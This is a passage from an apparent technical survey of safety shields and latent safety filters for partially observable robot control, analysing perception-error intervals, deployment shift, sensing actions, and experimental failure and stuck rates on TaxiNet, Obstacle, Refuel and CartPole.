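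The proof first assumes that the intervals are correct. The envelope then contains the true belief, so an allowed action is on the table's list for the true state with probability at least β. If it is, the agent stays in C with probability at least γ. The probability of staying in C for H steps is therefore at least (βγ)ᴴ.

With β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the bound is about 0.36. On TaxiNet, 66% to 73% of runs with these values avoided failure, depending on how Scarbro and Mangal chose the error rates within the intervals. To guarantee a 95% chance of avoiding failure over 20 steps, a designer would need a threshold of about 0.9974, which would block many more actions.

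Like the bound for visible states, the theorem doesn't cover what the agent does once it is stuck. An aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway, but it can't stop in the air.

It also assumes, as is standard for POMDPs, that each perception error is independent of earlier ones given the true state. This is doubtful for cameras. If a shadow on the taxiway causes an error in one image, it will probably cause another in the next, taken a fraction of a second later. The belief update treats the second image as independent evidence, so the belief becomes too confident. When one error makes another almost certain, the error rate at that moment lies far outside its interval, even though the long-run average lies inside.

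### When the light or the location changes

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish changes in the controller from what they call deployment shift, a change in the error rates themselves. They argue that the intervals offer some protection against deployment shift by allowing the rates to differ from their estimates. But the intervals are only wide enough to account for sampling error, and more data from the same conditions make them narrower. Suppose the robot's error rate is 1% by day and 5% at dusk. The interval from 100 daytime tests has an upper limit of 5.4% and happens to include the dusk rate, but with 1,000 daytime tests the upper limit falls to 1.8%, which excludes it.

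Combining images from all conditions doesn't solve the problem, as Watson and colleagues show for TaxiNet without a shield. They calculated the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far within 40 steps if it starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9:

| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
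| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One model from all images | 0.307 |

The combined model overestimates the system's danger by a factor of ten in bright light and greatly underestimates it in the dark. It treats the lighting as if it changed at random from one step to the next, but a dark taxiway usually stays dark.

The location also affects the risk of failure. In the same study, a simulated race car with a laser scanner failed with probability up to 0.069 on a track with four right turns and up to 0.338 on one with four left turns. Watson and colleagues build a separate model for each condition and combine the results. If the risk of every 20-step stretch is limited, whatever its condition, then the risk of any sequence of stretches is also limited, by the same formula as for single steps. A shield could similarly use separate models by making the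 lighting part of the hidden state, but the designer would need labelled images for every condition.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues test whether old intervals for error rates still hold in a new environment. They collect new labelled data there and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. For example, if the robot made 10 errors in 100 looks at dusk, there would be only about a 2% chance that the new rate was inside the old interval of 0.03% to 5.4%. When the probability is this low, the designer should build a new shield.

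Peper and colleagues calculate this probability for each state and use the median as the overall confidence, because the lowest value often comes from a state with very little data. However, the median can be 0.9 even if the old intervals are certainly wrong in nearly half the states, possibly including the most dangerous ones. They designed the method to verify a fixed controller, but the same check would work for the intervals in a shield.

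Other methods try to adapt without new labels. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) feeds a network's probabilities for each image into a planner's belief update. If the network is very uncertain, the planner either ignores the image or gives it less weight. This made the planner more robust to corrupted images, but it isn't a shield, and ignoring an image is not always cautious. If the current belief is that the road is clear, discarding a blurred image of a pedestrian leaves that belief in place. *When Environments Shift* (2026) adapts conformal prediction for robots that must avoid other moving agents in conditions that differ from the calibration data.

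### Safety filters without a list of states

All these shields need a finite list of states, which many robot tasks don't have. Latent safety filters instead use an encoder that compresses each observation into a vector of numbers, called a latent. A network called a world model learns to predict the next latent after an action, and a classifier estimates whether a latent means that the robot has failed. In one common version, the filter learns a safety value for each latent and intervenes when the value gets too low.

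Aliasing is a problem here too, because the encoder may give the same latent to a safe and an unsafe situation. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that a filter can produce unsafe policies if the latent lacks information that safety depends on, such as the temperature of a stove that looks the same hot or cold. If an action is unsafe in one of two situations that share a latent, a cautious filter has to refuse it in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how many safe actions filters refuse for this reason. It compares filters that use safety labels to train a classifier on an existing latent, to train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder. Its limit on accepted failures comes from conformal prediction, so it again requires exchangeable data.

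World models can also be wrong, particularly in situations unlike their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats predictions in such situations as failures, so the filter steers the robot away from them. According to the paper, this does not guarantee zero failures, since a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

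Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, instead compare each prediction with the latent computed from the next observation. Their filter considers all latents within a certain distance of the current one and uses the lowest safety value among them. When prediction errors grow, it increases this distance, which makes it more conservative. In simulations and on a real robot, the filter led to far fewer failures than earlier latent filters and still let the robot complete its tasks.

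Cao and Bansal prove a finite-time guarantee for the distance, but not for the learned safety values. Adaptive conformal methods of this kind generally limit only how often the distance is too small over a whole run, so it may still be too small when the robot is next to an obstacle.

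## How much shields block, and what sensing actions restore

A shield can keep an agent safe by blocking nearly everything it tries to do. In the 2026 comparison by Scarbro and Mangal, a support-based shield like that of Carr and colleagues left the agent stuck in 91% to 99% of runs on two of the four test problems. Some of this caution is needed to rule out all harm. The rest comes from the model, the algorithm or the agent's starting position. A shield can often be less cautious when the agent can gather information before it acts.

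### Why a support-based shield blocks so much

A belief support records which states are possible but not how probable they are. As Scarbro and Mangal point out, a state with probability 0.0001 therefore restricts the agent as much as one with probability 0.49. Adding a state to the support never adds an allowed action, and it can leave the agent with no allowed actions.

Uncertain movement adds more states to the support. Suppose a robot drives one cell per step along a dark corridor, with a 1% chance at each step of slipping forward an extra cell. After ten steps, it may have slipped zero to ten times, so its support contains 11 cells. The two cells nearest the start hold 99.6% of the probability, and the farthest has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The shield can allow only actions that are safe from all 11 cells.

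Neural perception makes the problem even harder. An observation removes a state from the support only if the observation is impossible in that state, and no finite set of test images can prove that. If a network never mistook R for L in 100 images, the Clopper–Pearson interval for that error rate still extends to 3.6%. A support-based shield that allowed for every such error could not use the images to rule out any states.

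With a correct model, an exact shield for an avoid specification blocks an action only if no policy could rule out harm afterwards. To allow that action, the designer has to accept some risk or give the agent more information. Other blocking is avoidable, because it occurs when a coarse model includes transitions that never happen or when an incomplete region leaves out harmless supports.

For a small model, a designer can measure these effects separately. A shield computed as if the agent could see the full state blocks only the actions that are unsafe because of the dynamics. An exact support-based shield for the same model also blocks actions that are unsafe because part of the state is hidden. Any other actions the deployed shield blocks are due to approximation, and repeating the calculation with a finer model shows how much of the blocking the coarse model caused.

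Counting how often the agent gets stuck or has an action blocked is more informative than measuring the size of the winning region. In experiments by Junges and colleagues, the region that first covered the agent's start had half as many supports as the final region in Evade(6,2), but only one 84,000th as many in Obstacle(8). These ratios exaggerate the difference in the agent's freedom, because each state added to a large support doubles its number of subsets, and many of those subsets never occur in a run. In Refuel(7,7), the final region contains about three in a trillion of the possible supports, yet the agent can start there and reach its goal.

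### Five shields on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal designed their comparison to test their own shields. They used TaxiNet, versions of the Obstacle and Refuel grids, and CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole.

| Shield | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Latest output | the newest perception output, without any history |
| Single belief | one belief, based on estimated error rates |
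| Envelope | limits that contain every belief the intervals allow |
| Sampling | up to 500 of the beliefs the intervals allow |
| Support-based | the states that are possible under the estimated error rates |

The first four shields apply the threshold rule with threshold β, the envelope and sampling shields at the worst belief they have.

A neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions. When a shield blocked its choice, the agent took a random allowed action instead. Each condition had 200 runs, which lasted 15 to 30 steps, depending on the problem, unless the agent failed or got stuck first. The error rates varied at random within the intervals in the uniform tests. For the adversarial tests, an optimizer chose fixed rates to make the agent fail or get stuck. The optimizer targeted the envelope shield where feasible, and the other shields were then tested at the same rates.

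Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of β from 0.50 to 0.95 and reported the one with the fewest failures, using the stuck rate to break ties. Choosing the best value after the runs makes these shields look slightly better than they are. The support-based shield has no threshold to tune. The table lists the percentage of runs that failed in the uniform tests, followed by the percentage that got stuck. The agent completed the remaining runs safely.

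| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many supports |

CartPole has 82 perception outputs for 82 states, so a single output nearly identifies the state and all the shields work about equally well. TaxiNet also has as many outputs as states, but they are much less reliable. Its support-based shield has an empty winning region, so it can't guarantee safety from any support. Obstacle has only three outputs for 50 states. In Refuel, the outputs hide the variables that show whether a collision or an empty tank is imminent.

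The adversarial tests gave similar results. The support-based shield left the agent stuck in 96.5% of TaxiNet runs and 98% of Obstacle runs. With the envelope shield, 27% of TaxiNet runs failed and 34.5% got stuck, while on Obstacle 7.5% failed and 78.5% got stuck. On CartPole, no more than 3% of runs failed with any shield. The largest change was in Refuel, where the single-belief shield's stuck rate fell from 84% to 58.5%.

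On Obstacle, the envelope shield clearly had fewer failures than the single-belief shield, but much of the improvement came from stopping the agent, since a run that gets stuck early can't fail later. Among the runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope shield and 34% with the single-belief shield. On TaxiNet, these rates were 32% and 42%. With 200 runs, the envelope and sampling shields are indistinguishable on TaxiNet.

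The envelope shield had a smaller advantage in a second TaxiNet experiment, which varied the width of the intervals. With β = 0.9 and adversarial error rates, its lowest failure rate was 27%, compared with 29.5% for the single-belief shield. At those settings, the agent completed 53.5% of its runs with the envelope shield and 70% with the single-belief shield.

The ranking also changes if the designer picks the threshold with the most completed runs. Here are the uniform results, with the percentage completed followed by the percentage failed:

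| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output | 36 / 64 | 9.5 / 12.5 | 98.5 / 1.5 | 97 / 3 |
| Single belief | 63 / 36 | 42 / 30 | 98.5 / 1.5 | 62 / 0.5 |
| Envelope | 53 / 25.5 | 31 / 20.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampling | 60 / 39 | 32.5 / 21.5 | 99.5 / 0.5 | 18.5 / 0.5 |
| Support-based | 0 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 98.5 / 1.5 | too many supports |

The shield without history did best on Refuel, which is surprising because history matters in this problem. The network received the last ten observations and actions, so it may have been good at the task already and needed little shielding, but the tables include no figures for an unshielded controller.

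Some of the envelope shield's caution comes from its approximation. Scarbro and Mangal measured this on TaxiNet by comparing an action's lowest safety score in the envelope with its lowest score among sampled beliefs. The average difference was only 0.048, but the largest difference within a run averaged 0.44, and in a tenth of runs it was at least 0.98. A difference that large means the action looks almost certainly safe under every sampled belief but almost certainly unsafe under some belief in the envelope. The samples can miss a bad belief that is possible, so this measure may overstate the avoidable caution. When the sampled beliefs assumed constant error rates, the average difference grew to 0.063. Allowing the rates to change at every step accounted for about a quarter of that larger figure.

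They also compared their shields with the conformal shield from an earlier project by Scarbro and colleagues, on which both of them had worked. The test used perception data from that project's simulated taxiway. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield let the agent complete only 2% of runs, and 12.5% failed. With the envelope shield, the agent completed 22% of runs and 32% failed. With the single-belief shield, it completed 38% and 47% failed. At its most permissive setting, the conformal shield never left the agent stuck, but 75% of runs failed. The paper gives 200 runs for every entry, although the error margins printed for the other shields match 100 runs. The conformal shield uses only the latest image, so the test doesn't show how prediction sets would perform if a shield combined them over time.

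### Why a sound shield had failures

The support-based shield failed in 1% to 2% of runs on Obstacle and CartPole, and in 3.5% to 9% on TaxiNet. A theorem guarantees that the shield never fails if the model includes every possible observation and the agent starts in a winning support. Scarbro and Mangal do not explain the failures, but the tests may have violated both assumptions.

This shield is based on estimated error rates. If an output never appeared for some state in the data, its estimated rate for that state is zero, so the shield rules out that state whenever the output appears. But the test runs drew their error rates from the intervals, which allow that output to occur in that state. The shield could then rule out the true state and allow a fatal action.

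This can't be the whole explanation, because on TaxiNet the winning region is empty and the shield should not allow any action. The failure rates suggest that some runs start in the failure state. If the starting state were chosen at random from all states, the agent would fail immediately in one of 16 runs on TaxiNet (6.25%), one of 50 on Obstacle (2%) and one of 82 on CartPole (1.2%). All the rates measured for the support-based shield are statistically compatible with these numbers. This is only an inference, but if it is correct, no shield could have prevented those failures.

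The starting position may also explain why the agent got stuck so often on Obstacle. An agent that starts inside an exact winning region never gets stuck if the model is correct. So in most runs, the agent must have started outside the region or received an output that was impossible under the model.

Scarbro and Mangal attribute the result to aliasing. However, the 37-state Obstacle grid of Junges and colleagues has only four observations, and the agent starts there in a winning support. Carr and colleagues found that shielded agents never crashed on this grid, and that even shielded agents acting at random reached the exit. Having few observations therefore doesn't by itself make a support-based shield unusable.

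### How looking enlarges the winning region

A harmless look that leaves the state unchanged splits the support into smaller ones, one for each possible result. It can't turn a winning support into a losing one, because every non-empty part of a winning support is also winning. Adding a look to the model can make a losing support winning, as it does for {L, R} if the robot in the dark can't stay.

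The agent only has to narrow down its state until the remaining possibilities share a safe action. If eight positions each require a different move, an agent whose sensor has two possible results needs at least three looks, because in the worst case each look leaves at least half of the positions. If four of the positions require left and the other four right, one look is enough if it separates the two groups. If the agent or its surroundings move between looks, sensing also has to rule out states faster than the movement adds them.

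Two of the grid worlds include sensing actions. In Rocks, the shield must stop the agent from collecting a rock until a sample shows that the rock is valuable. In Evade, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. Carr and colleagues show a run in which the shield blocks a move south at step 9 and the agent goes east instead. At step 25, the shield blocks both south and east. The agent then scans, which reduces the number of possible states.

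A shield blocks actions that might lead out of the winning region and treats all others alike, so it permits sensing actions but doesn't encourage them. Blocking other actions makes a random learner more likely to look, but the learner still has to discover that a scan, which brings no reward itself, can lead to one many steps later. Carr and colleagues suggest that future systems could also give the learner a measure of its distance from the goal, or contingency plans. A designer could instead add a small reward for looking, but if it is too large, the agent may keep looking instead of pursuing the goal.

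### When looking is risky or costly

Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is usually useful and safe, but not if there is a gas leak. As long as a leak is possible, a shield that prevents all harm has to block this action. Before the agent can switch on the light, it needs a harmless test that can rule out a leak with certainty.

A shield with a risk limit can compare the risks of sensing first and acting blindly. Suppose a robot has to leave its current position, which is equally likely to be L or R. Turning on a light would reveal which it is, but there is a leak with probability 0.02. Turning on the light first carries a total risk of 0.02, while moving blindly carries a risk of 0.5. With a limit of 0.05, the shield should allow the robot to turn on the light and block the blind move.

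Even harmless looks take time and energy. If each look is wrong 20% of the time, the robot in the dark needs three more readings for one side than for the other to bring the risk of moving below 0.05, which takes about five looks on average. A shield that protects the battery has to reserve enough charge for these looks. In Evade, scanning instead of moving also gives the faster robot time to approach.

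The threshold rule can't account for the charge that looking uses, because its table is for an agent that sees its state and never needs to look. The rule may therefore let the robot enter the dark with too little charge left for a single look.

### Choosing sensors and readings

When a shield blocks too much, the designer needs to know whether the cause is the sensors or the model. *Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) automates part of this diagnosis for controllers in general. The method starts with a coarse model and a set of sensors. If no controller can meet the specification, it examines a counterexample, which shows how the environment can defeat the controller. The counterexample may arise because the model merges states that behave differently, or because the sensors fail to distinguish states that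 require different actions.

The method then uses interpolation to refine the model or identify a sensor to add. Interpolation is a technique from logic that finds a formula separating two sets of cases. For the robot in the dark, the formula might be "the position is left of the middle". Fu and colleagues demonstrate the method on robot motion planning.

Sensing can also save computation. *Integrating active sensing into reactive synthesis with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) avoids solving the game of imperfect information by computing a strategy as if the state were visible, then alternating between acting and sensing. The robot in the dark would start with the rule "right at L, left at R" and look until it knew which half of the rule applied. The paper shows that the specification holds with probability one under an assumption about the available sensors that Fu and Topcu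 call mild. The hatch example shows why some such assumption is necessary, since after the drop the robot may be unable to look.

If an agent can take only a few readings, it should choose those that matter for safety. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) presents a method for planning the readings used by a monitor that predicts whether a system will be safe k steps ahead. Suppose a robot is about to move left and doesn't know which side it is on or the colour of the nearest wall, each of which has two equally likely values. Sensing either one would provide one bit of information about the state, but only the side determines whether the robot will fall. The method improves the prediction but does not block actions, so a designer would have to combine it with a shield.

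*Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) trains one policy both to complete a task and to gather information, which may serve a purpose other than the task. For example, a patrolling robot may also try to learn a hidden fact. Training reduces the uncertainty that remains about that fact after the observations, measured by entropy. The method finds a locally optimal policy and does not require the task to succeed with probability one, so it can't replace a zero-risk shield.

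### Remedies for a stuck agent

A designer should first check whether the model includes a harmless way to wait. If the TaxiNet model let the aircraft stop and take another picture, the agent could wait in many of the runs that now count as stuck. More pictures would help only to the extent that their errors are independent. CartPole has no harmless waiting action, because the pole falls if the controller does nothing.

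Where waiting is impossible, a fallback controller can choose the least dangerous action. This lets the agent continue acting but can't restore a zero-risk guarantee. If the fallback could avoid all harm from every possible state, an exact shield would already have allowed its action.

A better sensor can preserve the guarantee, but the kind of improvement needed depends on the type of shield. Reducing the robot's error rate from 1% to 0.01% helps a threshold shield a great deal but doesn't help a support-based shield, which needs readings that never occur in the wrong state. Two touch sensors, one that responds only at L and one that responds only at R, would be enough for a support-based shield even if each failed to respond half the time.

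Dropping unlikely states gives up the zero-risk guarantee but can still limit the risk of a whole run. In the corridor example, ignoring positions that require three or more slips removes eight of the 11 cells. The robot is in one of those eight about once in 9,000 runs. If a shield drops states with a total probability of at most ε at each step, the chance that it drops the true state within n steps is at most nε. For ε = 0.0001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01. As long as the true state remains in the set, the agent stays safe. The nε bound requires correct probabilities, and the shield has to track the full belief to calculate how much probability it drops.

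Lowering the threshold β can increase failures slightly or substantially. For the single-belief shield on TaxiNet, reducing it from 0.95 to 0.90 cut the stuck rate from 15.5% to 1%, while failures rose only from 35.5% to 36%. On Obstacle, the same change cut the stuck rate from 52.5% to 28% but raised failures from 16% to 30%. A designer therefore has to test several thresholds on the specific problem and confirm the chosen one with new runs.
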